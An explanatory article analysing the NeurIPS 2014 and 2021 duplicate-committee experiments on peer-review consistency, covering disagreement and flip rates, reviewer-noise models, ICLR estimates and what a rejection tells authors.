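# The NeurIPS Consistency Experiments: How Much of Conference Acceptance Is Chance

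## How the two experiments were run and what they found

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018), a machine learning conference, ran experiments to test the consistency of its peer review. Each time, they sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate groups of reviewers and compared the groups' decisions. The groups disagreed about roughly one paper in four, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

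Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and a NeurIPS paper helps a career. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions (24.52%), according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Authors have long suspected that luck affects these decisions, but a paper ordinarily gets only one set of reviewers, so nobody can see what another set would have decided. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, notes that only the two NeurIPS experiments have measured this directly.

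### How NeurIPS judges a paper

Authors submit their paper without their names on it. Several reviewers, most of them researchers in the same field, each write a report and give the paper an overall score. In 2021 the scale ran from 1 ("trivial or wrong") to 10, where 5 meant just below the acceptance threshold and 6 meant just above it. The authors had a week to reply to the reports, and then the reviewers discussed the paper and could change their scores.

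An area chair oversees the reviews of each paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs each supervise a few area chairs and try to keep their standards consistent, and the program chairs, who run the process, help settle the final decisions. The 2021 conference had more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs, 95 senior area chairs and four program chairs. Accepted papers are graded as posters, spotlights or orals, and the authors present orals as talks. In 2021 the conference accepted 2,334 papers, of which 2,019 were posters, 260 were spotlights and 55 were orals.

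Reviewers' scores guide the decision but don't determine it. Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who attended the 2014 conference, heard from area chair Jacob Abernethy that, roughly, papers averaging above 6.5 were nearly always accepted that year, papers below 6 were nearly always rejected, and the committee spent its time on those in between. The procedure is still broadly the same. Under the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors respond to their reviews before the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, and authors cannot see the last part of that discussion.

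### The 2014 experiment

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs in 2014, wanted to know how the conference would change if the review process were run again. They received 1,678 submissions and picked 170 at random to be duplicated, meaning that two committees would review them separately. For these papers they divided the program committee in two. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2015) describes the division as random for reviewers, with some manual selection so that both halves had experts in every area. Reviewers did not know which papers were duplicated. If either committee accepted a duplicated paper, the conference accepted it.

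Four of the 170 papers dropped out before the end, through withdrawal or early rejection. The two committees decided the remaining 166 as follows.

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 1 accepted** | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| **Committee 1 rejected** | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| **Total** | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers (25.9%). One committee accepted 21 papers that the other rejected, and the other accepted 22 that the first rejected. Before reviewing began, Cortes had forecast a disagreement rate of 25% and Lawrence 20%.

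The two committees made 87 acceptances between them, and 43 of these were for the papers on which they disagreed. This share, 43/87 or 49.4%, is the flip rate, the probability that a paper that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Lawrence reports its complement, accept precision, which is the share of acceptances that the other committee confirmed (44/87, or 50.6%).

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Lawrence suggests that an author about to submit should look at the disagreement rate, since it covers every paper, while someone browsing the posters at the conference would want accept precision. The disagreement rate is much lower because both committees rejected 101 of the 166 papers. At a selective conference, two committees will each reject most papers, so they will often reject the same ones even if they choose carelessly.

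The results therefore need to be compared with pure chance. If each committee accepted a share *a* of the papers by lottery, the probability that the first would accept a paper and the second reject it would be *a*(1 − *a*). The reverse is equally likely, so the expected disagreement rate is 2*a*(1 − *a*). The expected flip rate is 1 − *a*, because a lottery rejects a paper with that probability whatever the other committee decided. In 2014 the committees accepted papers in 87 of 332 decisions, so *a* was 26.2%. A lottery at that rate would have produced 38.7% disagreement and a flip rate of 73.8%. (Lawrence rounds *a* to a quarter and gets 37.5% and 75%.) The real committees' disagreement and flip rates were both about a third lower than the lottery's.

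The improvement is the same on both because the flip rate always equals the disagreement rate divided by 2*a*. This follows because every disagreement contains exactly one acceptance, and the two committees together accept 2*a* times the number of papers. Anyone who knows the disagreement rate and the right acceptance rate can therefore work out the flip rate without seeing the table.

Because the sample was small, Lawrence estimated the uncertainty in the results. He treated each paper as having one of three outcomes (accepted by both committees, by one or by neither), started from a prior that gave every combination of probabilities equal weight, and updated it with the observed counts of 22, 43 and 101. This gave an accept precision of 0.51 ± 0.13 (two standard deviations). He would have expected 38% to 64% of the papers at the 2014 conference to be the same if a new committee had chosen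 them, compared with about 25% under random selection. The committees clearly did better than chance, but the experiment was too small to show whether the flip rate was nearer to two fifths or three fifths.

### The 57% figure

Many people first learned of the result through a different number, which Price gave in a guest blog post in December 2014. Price wrote that one committee had rejected about 57% of the papers the other accepted, and concluded that most papers at NIPS would be rejected if the conference reran its review. Lawrence, who collected the reactions in *blogs on the nips experiment* (2015), thought this post had done the most to make the experiment known. People still quote the 57% figure.

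Price knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 of 166 papers and that the conference had asked each committee to accept 22.5%, which is 37 or 38 papers. If the 43 disagreements were split as evenly as possible, one committee rejected 21 of the 37 or 22 of the 38 papers that the other accepted, or about 57%. With a lottery at the same acceptance rate, that share would have been 77.5%.

The reasoning is sound, but one committee accepted 43 of the duplicated papers and the other 44, about 26% rather than 22.5%. Price had noticed that the number might vary, because the committees also had other papers to judge, and had called this a minor effect. It changed the result by about eight percentage points, since dividing 25.9% by twice 22.5% gives 57.6%, while dividing it by twice 26.2% gives 49.4%.

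Others made the same assumption. Lance Fortnow, in *The NIPS Experiment* (2014), repeated the 57% figure and listed the outcomes it implies: about 16 papers accepted by both committees, 43 by only one and 107 by neither. The actual counts were 22, 43 and 101. John Langford, in *The NIPS experiment* (2015), called the flip rate "arbitrariness" and estimated it at about 60%, using an acceptance rate of 22%.

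Price had given the estimate a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75%, and the corrected figure falls inside it. But the 2014 table only supports the statement that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by another committee, not that most would have been. Even half is more than the roughly 30% that most of the people Price talked to had expected.

### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many papers. That year's program chairs, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, repeated the experiment to find out whether decisions had become less consistent. Their full report is *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

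The 2021 organizers chose 10% of submissions uniformly at random and assigned each of these papers two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. OpenReview, the online submission platform, then copied each paper, and the organizers randomly divided its area chairs and reviewers between the original and the copy. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. This method in effect split the program committee anew for each paper, rather than once for all duplicated papers as Cortes and Lawrence had done, and gave the organizers more freedom to match reviewers to subjects.

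The chairs' report does not state how many reviewers each copy had. Huang estimates from a sample of public reviews that there were usually about four, but warns that the sample may be skewed high.

None of the committees knew about the experiment. To keep it hidden, OpenReview gave the copies identification numbers left over from withdrawn submissions. The authors learned of the experiment by email the day before they received their reviews. The email asked them to answer each set of reviews independently and to tell nobody. As in 2014, a paper was accepted if either committee accepted it, unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a main result that the authors could not easily fix. Four papers were rejected because of such flaws. The rule led to the acceptance of 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected and raised the conference's acceptance rate from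 24.6% to 25.6%.

When the initial reviews went out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review. In the table below, the rows show what the committee for the original recommended, and the columns show what the committee for the copy recommended.

| Original ↓ / Copy → | Oral | Spotlight | Poster | Reject | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oral** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Spotlight** | 0 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 25 |
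| **Poster** | 2 | 7 | 74 | 94 | 0 | 177 |
| **Reject** | 0 | 13 | 83 | 462 | 0 | 558 |
| **Withdrawn** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 118 | 118 |
| **Total** | 2 | 23 | 170 | 569 | 118 | 882 |

If all three grades count as acceptance, both committees accepted the same 99 papers and disagreed on 203 of the 882, or 23.0%. They accepted 206 originals and 195 copies, an average of 22.7%. Accepting papers at random at that rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement.

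In 2021, the flip rate, or the share of acceptances that the other committee rejected, was 50.6% (203/401). A lottery would have given 77.3%. The flip rate and the overall rate of disagreement were both 35% lower than chance would produce. A paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% probability of being accepted by the other, compared with 17.6% (43/245) in the 2014 table.

The larger sample in 2021 makes the estimate of the disagreement rate more precise. Huang's 95% interval is 20.2% to 25.8% for 2021, compared with 19.2% to 32.6% for 2014. Huang's interval for the 2021 flip rate is about 45% to 57%. This interval accounts for the 401 acceptances belonging to only 302 papers.

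The figure 50.6% appears in both experiments and has caused confusion, because it is the accept precision in 2014 but the flip rate in 2021. Treating the two as the same quantity makes the results look identical, when they differ by about one point. The 2021 report also gives the size of the 2014 experiment as 116 papers, a misprint for 166.

Papers that one committee recommended as spotlights were rejected by the other about as often as those recommended as posters. Committees recommended 48 papers as spotlights, and in 26 cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper. For posters the share was 177 of 347 (51%), and the three-point gap is too small to be meaningful with only 48 spotlights. In their first account of the results, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues highlighted the especially high disagreement over which papers deserved a spotlight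 or an oral. Only three papers received a spotlight recommendation from both committees. Six papers were recommended as orals, and the other committee rejected none of them but recommended all six as posters.

### Limits of the two designs

Including the 118 withdrawn papers lowers the 2021 disagreement rate. Their authors withdrew them after seeing the initial reviews, so neither committee reached a decision, but the headline figure includes them as agreements. This has some justification, since Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that authors were more likely to withdraw after bad reviews, and most of these papers were probably heading for two rejections. But the 2014 table excludes papers that dropped out, so a fair comparison must exclude them from 2021 too. Huang does this and finds disagreement on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. The table below applies the same correction to the other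 rates.

| | 2014 (166 papers) | 2021, all (882) | 2021, without withdrawn (764) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% | 26.2% |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% | 26.6% |
| Disagreement by lottery | 38.7% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Flip rate | 49.4% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Flip rate by lottery | 73.8% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.6% | 14.9% | 18.0% |

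The apparent fall in disagreement from 25.9% to 23.0% disappears when withdrawn papers are excluded. The flip rate does not change, because withdrawn papers were never accepted, so it is the safer number to quote.

The choice of figure matters when people use the experiments as a benchmark. *APRES* (2026), a study of AI systems that revise and evaluate papers, compares the disagreement between pairs of language models with the human rates of 23% and 25.9%. Each model in that test accepts the top quarter of papers and rejects the rest. Because no papers are withdrawn, the 2021 human rate of 26.6% is a closer comparison than 23%.

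Authors may also have affected the 2021 result. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed response only for the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers the authors commented on that copy alone. Neglecting the other copy could lead one committee to reject a paper that both would otherwise have accepted, creating a disagreement that the reviewers had not caused. These 50 papers had little effect on the result, because the conference accepted only two of them. Milder neglect is harder to rule out. The committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment. That gap is too large to put down to sampling error, and the chairs suspect that the authors' divided effort may explain it.

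The weak point of the 2014 experiment was that the area chairs knew which papers were duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence told them to give these papers no special treatment, but Lawrence concedes that the chairs may have favored them slightly. Counting all papers sent for review, the two committees accepted between 25% and 26% of the duplicated papers, compared with 23.1% for the rest of the conference. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. If the chairs did favor the duplicated papers, the experiment measured a slightly more lenient process than the one other papers went through.

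The disagreement rate also treats narrow and wide disagreements between committees the same. In 2021 area chairs could mark a recommendation as able to move up or down a grade. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a poster that could move down as consistent with a rejection, and a rejection that could move up as consistent with an ordinary poster, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. The lower figure is approximate because some area chairs changed a recommendation late without updating the mark. In nine cases, a duplicated paper ended up as a rejection that could supposedly move down.

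Comparing two committees' decisions reveals noise, which is variation between committees judging the same paper. It cannot reveal a bias that both committees share, because they would agree on the wrong answer, so neither experiment tested whether the committees were right. Price, for example, recommends hiding authors' names from reviewers even though this probably makes decisions less consistent by weakening a shared preference for established researchers.

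## Why two committees disagree, and whether it has grown worse

Price offered a rule of thumb that closely matches the 2014 result. Suppose every committee rejects the weaker half of the submissions and flips a fair coin for each of the rest. Each committee then accepts a quarter of all papers. Two committees disagree when a paper is in the better half and their coins land differently, which happens for 25% of submissions. Each committee also rejects half of the papers the other accepts, a flip rate of 50%. The actual figures were 25.9% and 49.4%.

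Price thought this too crude, because some very good papers must have better than even odds. His "messy middle" model adds a group of papers that every committee would accept, and leaves only the papers in between to chance. Several versions fit the experiment's results. In one, 7% of submissions are certain to be accepted, none are certain to be rejected, and chance decides the other 93%. In another, 6% are certain to be accepted, 25% are certain to be rejected, and chance decides the other 69%.

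Price fitted these versions to an acceptance rate of 22.5%, but the actual rate was 26.2%. Correcting this raises the share of submissions certain to be accepted in the first version from 7% to about 10%, or 40% of accepted papers, but barely changes the coin-flip model.

The 2014 table isn't enough to tell which model is right, because it gives only an acceptance rate and a disagreement rate, and many mixtures of certainty and chance produce the same pair. The difference matters for an excellent paper, which has even odds of acceptance under the coin-flip model but may be sure of acceptance under the others. In 2021, about half of the papers that one committee chose as spotlights were rejected by the other, which suggests that papers sure of acceptance are few or hard to recognize.

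### Shared quality and personal opinion

Paper quality varies by degrees rather than falling into separate groups. Abernethy suggested to Price a "noisy scoring" model, in which each paper has a true score and each reviewer reports that score with a random error. Price calculated that the model would fit the 2014 result if the errors had a standard deviation between one and four times that of the true scores. He pointed out that any conference could estimate both standard deviations from its ordinary reviews, without a second committee.

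Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, published such an estimate for the 2014 conference, using about 6,000 scores that 1,474 reviewers gave to 1,678 papers. Their model splits the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* into three parts:

*score*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive, *b* is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this particular paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness or generosity, and 1.27 for personal opinion. The program chairs corrected scores for harshness or generosity, which left a variance of 2.55, about half of which came from personal opinion.

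This is the source of the claim that reviewing is "50% subjective". The figure describes variation in individual reviewers' scores, not the share of decisions that are arbitrary. Cortes and Lawrence call the part of the scores that reviewers share objective, but it includes anything they agree on, even a common prejudice.

A variance of 1.27 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1 points on the ten-point scale. Averaging three reviewers' scores reduces this to about 0.65 points. According to Abernethy, only half a point separated papers that were almost sure of rejection from papers that were almost sure of acceptance, so a new set of three reviewers could easily move a paper from one group to the other.

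To see whether personal opinion could explain the split decisions, Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees of three reviewers who scored papers according to the model. The simulated accept precision was 61% to 63%, compared with the 50.6% they had observed. They thought this gap could be sampling error, but added that the simulation might be too optimistic because it left out discussions among reviewers and area chairs.

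The correlation between the two committees' average scores suggests that sampling error is not the whole explanation. Cortes and Lawrence measured it at 0.55, and compared it with a prediction of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. But 0.50 is the correlation the model predicts between two single reviews. Personal opinions partly cancel out in an average, so for committees of three the prediction should be

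1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) ≈ 0.75.

Cortes and Lawrence do not make the following calculation, but it agrees with their simulation. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts the top 23%, a correlation of 0.75 gives an accept precision of 62%. The measured correlation of 0.55 gives 49%, or 52% at the duplicated papers' acceptance rate of 26.2%. The committees therefore agreed on decisions about as often as the correlation between their scores implies. That correlation still needs explaining, because it was about three standard errors below the model's prediction.

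One likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other by reading each other's reports and discussing the paper. The model counts any agreement they reach as shared quality. Huang cites work by Amir Hossein Kargaran and colleagues, who found that disagreement among reviewers at another conference fell by 9% to 10% after authors replied. Agreement reached this way may not extend to a second committee. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the correlation between the two committees' average scores in 2021 was 0.575 before the discussions and 0.586 after them. Reviewers on the same committee may also think alike from the start, for instance because they work in the same specialty.

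If such committee effects explain the whole gap, then about 37% of the variance in a single corrected score comes from the paper, 13% from the committee and 50% from the individual reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence found in their simulation that adding reviewers improves consistency, with diminishing returns. But with committee effects of this size, even an unlimited number of reviewers would raise the correlation between committees to only about 0.73.

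Reviewers may also disagree because they value different things. Cortes and Lawrence note that reviewers gave a single score for soundness, clarity, originality and significance, and each decided how to weigh them. They propose separate scores, which the program committee would combine by an agreed rule. The 2014 form did include a separate yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact, but the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27. The correlation may be low partly because a yes-or-no answer carries less information than a ten-point score.

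### How area chairs explained the disagreements

For the 203 papers that only one committee had accepted in 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and discussion, and asked what they now thought. They received answers about 99 of these papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right.

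In many borderline cases, the decisions differed because one committee felt slightly more generous or more excited about the work. In other cases, experts disagreed about the value of a contribution or the seriousness of a limitation. Sometimes one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. More careful checking could have prevented some disagreements of this last kind, but it would not resolve differences in taste.

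The chairs probably judged their own decisions too favorably. If one committee was right and the other wrong, and both had answered candidly, "we were right" and "they were right" should have been about equally common, but respondents preferred their own decision by more than six to one. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that people are slow to change their opinions, and that the chairs who answered may have been the more diligent ones. Only 18 papers had answers from both committees, too few to test this.

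Area chairs' recommendations during review suggest a smaller share of borderline cases than the survey does. Counting near-threshold decisions as agreement removes about three in ten of the disagreements, compared with nearly half in the survey. The committees also disagreed on some papers that neither considered borderline. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions.

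### Why stricter selection makes decisions less consistent

The area chairs' marks also allowed Beygelzimer and colleagues to estimate what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Flip rate by lottery | Improvement on lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 8% |
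| All except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 25% |
| As recommended in 2021 | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 35% |
| Also rejections that could move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 35% |

(The chairs' report gives 5.8% disagreement for the first row, but its own counts, 48 disagreements among 882 papers, come to 5.4%.)

Part of the rise in the flip rate would happen even in a lottery. But the committees' advantage over a lottery also shrinks, from 35% to 8%. A paper usually needs both high quality and favorable reviewers to score near the very top. A second committee will see the same quality, but its reviewers may be less favorable.

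Even so, noisy scores may not fully explain the disagreement in the top row. If both committees had picked the 3.1% of papers with the highest average scores, a correlation of 0.586 would imply a flip rate of about 74%, with around seven papers in common, but they had only three. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that orals and spotlights depend on more than scores, including how many people a paper is likely to interest.

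Accepting more papers than in 2021 would lower the flip rate to 42.7%, but the rate would fall just as much if papers were accepted at random. The disagreement rate would rise, because the two committees would choose from a larger group of middling papers. The chairs concluded that accepting far fewer papers could make the conference considerably more arbitrary, while accepting more might not make it noticeably less arbitrary.

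### Whether the noise has grown

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that reviewing became noisier between 2014 and 2021, though researchers often complain that it has as the conference has grown. The rates of disagreement were similar, and so were the correlations between committees' scores (0.55 and 0.586). However, the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a change of several percentage points in the disagreement rate. Papers also probably had four reviewers in 2021, compared with three in 2014, and the extra review could have hidden a slight decline in each reviewer's reliability.

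Researchers sometimes cite the 2021 experiment for the opposite of what it found. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, cite it as showing that arbitrariness grows with scale. Their own research concerns a different problem. They examined 50,289 papers submitted between 2021 and 2026 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference, and found that the same average score meant different odds of acceptance in different research topics. Among papers scoring about 5.0, the average acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favored topics and 6.6% in the five least favored.

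Those are extremes, and they pool six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Xu and colleagues cannot say whether area chairs were correcting for harsher scoring in some fields or treating those fields unfairly. Either way, a steady difference between topics is not noise, because two committees that both applied it would agree.

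#### Estimates from ICLR

ICLR publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so Huang could estimate disagreement there without a second committee. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025, when annual submissions grew about 24-fold. For each year, Huang first used the spread of scores to separate differences between papers from differences between reviewers. Huang fitted a second model to the conference's actual decisions to convert a set of scores into acceptance or rejection. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper, with three reviewers each until 2020 and four from 2021, and counted how often their decisions differed.

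The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. These figures are not directly comparable with those from NeurIPS, because the expected disagreement depends on the acceptance rate, and ICLR accepted 31% to 43% of the papers it decided on.

To check the method, Huang applied the 2021 model at the NeurIPS acceptance rate and compared the result with the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per committee, the simulation gave 21.9% disagreement, well below the 26.6% observed in the experiment. With three, it gave 24.0%, within the margin of error.

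The method therefore probably understates disagreement. Like the Cortes–Lawrence model, it counts agreement that reviewers reach through discussion as agreement about quality. It also assumes that every area chair would make the same decision from the same scores. When Huang added randomness to that step, disagreement rose to 25.7%, enough by itself to close most of the gap. The check is better at ruling out reliable reviewers than unreliable ones. A simulation with much noisier reviewers gave 25.6%, which would also have passed the check.

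Huang found no robust trend. With the actual number of reviewers in each year, disagreement rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance. With two reviewers per paper every year, it rose by a statistically significant 0.62 points a year. But withdrawals also grew, from none on record in 2017 to a quarter of submissions in 2025. Most withdrawn papers had low scores, so this left a larger share of borderline papers. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the rise fell to 0.21 points a year and was no longer significant.

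Disagreement could still have risen slowly. With nine yearly figures, Huang could reliably detect a rise only if it was at least 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, or about five points over the whole period.

#### NeurIPS since 2021

By 2025, NeurIPS received more than twice as many submissions as it had at the second experiment. It had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs. The 2026 conference has sites in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before (NeurIPS, 2026).

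The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs believed that growth was making reviews noisier. They said they had recruited more first-time area chairs and that new topics sometimes lacked experienced reviewers. They had also relied less on reviewers' preferences, to prevent groups of authors from arranging to review each other's papers, and this probably led to poorer matches between reviewers and papers. Some reviewers raised their scores to end an argument with the authors, but stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. The chairs tried to compensate by looking closely at contested papers. They thought that decisions had on balance met the standards of earlier years, but reported no measurement of consistency.

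Only another duplicate-committee experiment could test these impressions directly, and as of October 2026 Huang listed only two, from 2014 and 2021. NeurIPS did pilot other changes in 2026, described in its *Refining the Review Cycle*. Area chairs tell authors which criticisms matter most before the authors reply, and they discuss standards with other chairs in their field before submissions close. This could make committees within a field more consistent, but the organizers cannot measure by how much without duplicated papers.

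The same limitation applies to the 2026 trial of AI-assisted reviewing at NeurIPS. For each paper, the organizers randomly assign participating reviewers to work without AI, to use a language model as they like, or to use it with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. The trial can show whether area chairs consider AI-assisted reviews better, but not whether two committees using AI would agree more often, or whether any extra agreement would come from better judgment or from consulting the same model.

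## What a rejection tells an author

Researchers often cite the experiments to console authors after a rejection. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and mentors newcomers to AI safety research, did so in a 2025 note for people answering NeurIPS reviews for the first time. Nanda called peer review "a ridiculous random number generator", mentioned that a second committee rejects half of all spotlight papers, and advised authors not to tie their self-worth to the result.

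Nanda's note advises authors to allow for their own defensiveness and then use any criticism that makes sense. Reviewers often complain that a paper is badly written, for example, and Nanda thinks they are often right. The blog post *peer review* (2026) goes further, arguing that if three knowledgeable reviewers all miss a paper's central result, the paper as written is not getting it across, even if the reviewers were careless. This advice is compatible with the experiments, which measured how much decisions vary, because an author can check whether a proof has a gap without knowing how another committee would have voted.

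John Langford, who had helped run another large machine learning conference in 2012, offered similar comfort after the first experiment. Langford wrote in Communications of the ACM in January 2015 that rejections of good papers had been very hard to accept, and that recognizing the process as arbitrary had helped. Now that there was proof of this, Langford wrote, new authors "need not be so discouraged". Langford called the outcome "mostly arbitrary", relying on the early overestimate of the flip rate, but also stressed that the decisions were better than a lottery.

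The 2021 program chairs, Beygelzimer and colleagues, were more cautious. They encouraged authors to avoid "excessive discouragement" because there was a real possibility that a rejection reflected the review process more than the paper.

In a later, longer guide, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda argues that reviewers favor work that feels new and exciting over work that seems strange or challenges their beliefs, and cites the 2021 experiment as evidence. The experiment doesn't show this, because it could not detect a bias that both committees shared.

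In the guide, Nanda also thinks a rejection can matter even to an author who doesn't take it personally, because a first-author paper at a top conference can meaningfully boost a career, especially if it is the researcher's first or second. Nanda therefore recommends spending most of a project on doing the best science possible and packaging it for reviewers near the end. If the packaging makes the work worse, the authors can undo it before posting the paper publicly.

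### How much one decision changes the odds

The 2021 results show how much one committee's decision should change an author's expectations of another committee's decision. The percentages below come from the table in Beygelzimer and colleagues. The last column gives the odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection), which the chairs did not calculate.

| First committee's decision | Chance that the second committee accepts | Odds of acceptance |
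|---|---|---|
| Not known | 22.7% | 0.29 |
| Rejected | 14.9% | 0.18 |
| Accepted | 49.4% | 0.98 |

A rejection cuts the odds that a second committee will accept the paper by about 40%, and an acceptance more than triples them. Leaving out withdrawn papers changes these figures only a little, to a 38% cut and a factor of 2.7. In a lottery, the first decision would make no difference and the chance would be 22.7% in every row. "Random number generator" is an exaggeration, since a second committee was more than three times as likely to accept a paper that the first had accepted as one that the first had rejected.

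A rejection changes the odds less than an acceptance does because most papers get rejected, including many good ones. An accepted paper had slightly less than an even chance of being accepted by the other committee, so an author who blames bad luck for rejections should also credit luck for some acceptances.

Authors also see their scores, which are more informative than the decision. In 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. If scores follow a normal distribution and each committee accepts the top 22.7%, a paper that just missed the cutoff would have about a 35% chance of acceptance by a second committee, so its author has good reason to blame luck. A paper with an average score would have about an 18% chance. One that scored a standard deviation below average would have about a 5% chance, which leaves its author very little reason to blame luck.

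Several rejections in a row are stronger evidence that a paper is weak than a single rejection. In Price's coin-flip model, every committee rejects the weaker half of submissions and flips a coin for each of the rest. One rejection lowers the probability that a paper is in the better half from 1/2 to 1/3, which leaves it a 17% chance of acceptance by the next committee. That chance falls to 10% after two rejections and about 6% after three. These low chances are a reason to revise the paper, since they assume that authors resubmit it unchanged.

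Real resubmissions also differ from the experiments in that later reviewers may know about the earlier rejection. The survey *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes a well-documented "resubmission bias": on average, reviewers who know that another conference rejected a paper judge it more harshly. An unlucky rejection can therefore make later ones more likely if the conference publishes rejected submissions with their reviews, as ICLR does. In the survey, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid such conferences, and more than half of those who explained why mentioned this bias.

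### How well authors predict decisions

Rejections may also hurt because authors expect too much. Shortly after the 2021 submission deadline, the conference asked authors to estimate the probability that it would accept each of their papers, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Authors gave 9,907 estimates covering 6,278 papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*.

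Authors' median estimate of their paper's chance of acceptance was 70%, nearly three times the actual acceptance rate of 25.8%. About half of the estimates were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Estimates up to about 35% were fairly accurate, but above that they had no correlation with whether the paper was accepted.

More experienced authors were only slightly better at predicting whether their papers would be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors invited to review for the conference scored 0.36, and those invited to serve as area chairs or senior area chairs scored 0.33. Someone who answered 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19.

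The survey received only 26.7% of possible responses, but the papers they covered had an acceptance rate of 27%, so it did not draw mainly on authors with weak papers. Some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, but the organizers had promised confidentiality, and exaggeration seems unlikely to explain a threefold error.

In the survey, authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same pair of joint papers disagreed with each other almost as often, 32% of the time, so an author's disagreement with the decisions doesn't prove that the committees got it wrong.

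Reviewers disagreed with authors over the ranking of papers about as often as co-authors, who knew the work intimately, disagreed with each other. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that ranking papers objectively may be fundamentally hard or even impossible. A less radical explanation is that one person's papers are often similar in quality, which would make them hard to rank even if each had a true quality.

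In a second survey, after the initial reviews came out, authors said in about half of responses that the reviews had changed their opinion of the paper. For papers the conference later rejected, authors reported a more positive opinion in over 30% of responses. The response rate was only 12.3%, so these shares are less reliable.

#### A dissenting author

At least one author finds decisions predictable. In a comment on johnswentworth's LessWrong post *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), a user called Hastings wrote that complaints about random and unfair reviewing "seem to basically just not be true". Hastings had submitted about ten papers as first or second author, of which six were accepted, and reported predicting the decisions with close to 100% accuracy. Another user, Nathaniel Monson, replied that a committee's spotlight papers are more likely than not to be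 rejected by a similar committee.

Both can be right, because Monson's figure concerns papers that one committee had already chosen for distinction, while Hastings was describing all of one author's submissions. Across all papers in 2021, the two committees reached the same decision 77% of the time, mostly because both rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it. An author who could predict decisions as well as a second committee would be right about 77% of the time, or 73% leaving out withdrawn papers. If such authors each made ten predictions, between 21% and 29% of them would get at least nine right.

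This comparison is rough, and probably generous to Hastings, whose acceptance rate was well above average. Acceptances are harder to predict than rejections, as the survey of authors also suggests. But Hastings did not say when the predictions were made. Decisions are much easier to predict after the reviews arrive, because they mostly follow the scores. Accurate predictions made at that point would show that area chairs treat scores predictably, but not whether other reviewers would have given the same scores.

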